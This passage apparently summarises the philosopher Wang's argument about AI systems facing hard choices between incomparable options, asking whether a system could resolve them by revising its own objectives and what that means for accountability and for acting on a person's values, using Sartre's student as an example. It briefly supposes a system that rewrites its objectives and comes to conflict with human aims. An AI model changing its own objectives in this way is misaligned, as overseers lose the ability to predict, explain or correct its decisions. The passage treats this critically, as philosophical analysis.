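Wang considers a further possibility for a system that can't ask and shouldn't pick arbitrarily. The system could resolve the choice itself by deliberating until it came to prefer one option, as people sometimes do. Tossing a coin or applying a fixed set of weights wouldn't count, because the system's own objectives have to change.

Wang knows of no technology that can do this. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but they do so through learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes.

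Even if an AI system could resolve hard choices by revising its own objectives, there would be good reasons not to allow it. The system might adopt objectives that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be even harder to explain. Some trade-offs may also be for people to make, even if a machine could make them well. However, choosing at random weakens the link between an agent and its actions. If we wanted to hold an AI system accountable for a hard choice, it would have to resolve that choice rather than leave it to chance. Wang calls this a big "if", since most philosophers doubt that AI systems can be accountable, and doesn't conclude whether they should be allowed to resolve hard choices.

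The case for letting a system resolve choices is especially weak when it acts for one person. When Sartre's student deliberates, he is partly deciding what kind of person to be, and he ends up with a new preference. If a system deliberated for him, the new preference would be the system's, and he would still be unable to rank joining against staying. The system would have no better claim to be acting on his values than if it had tossed a coin.
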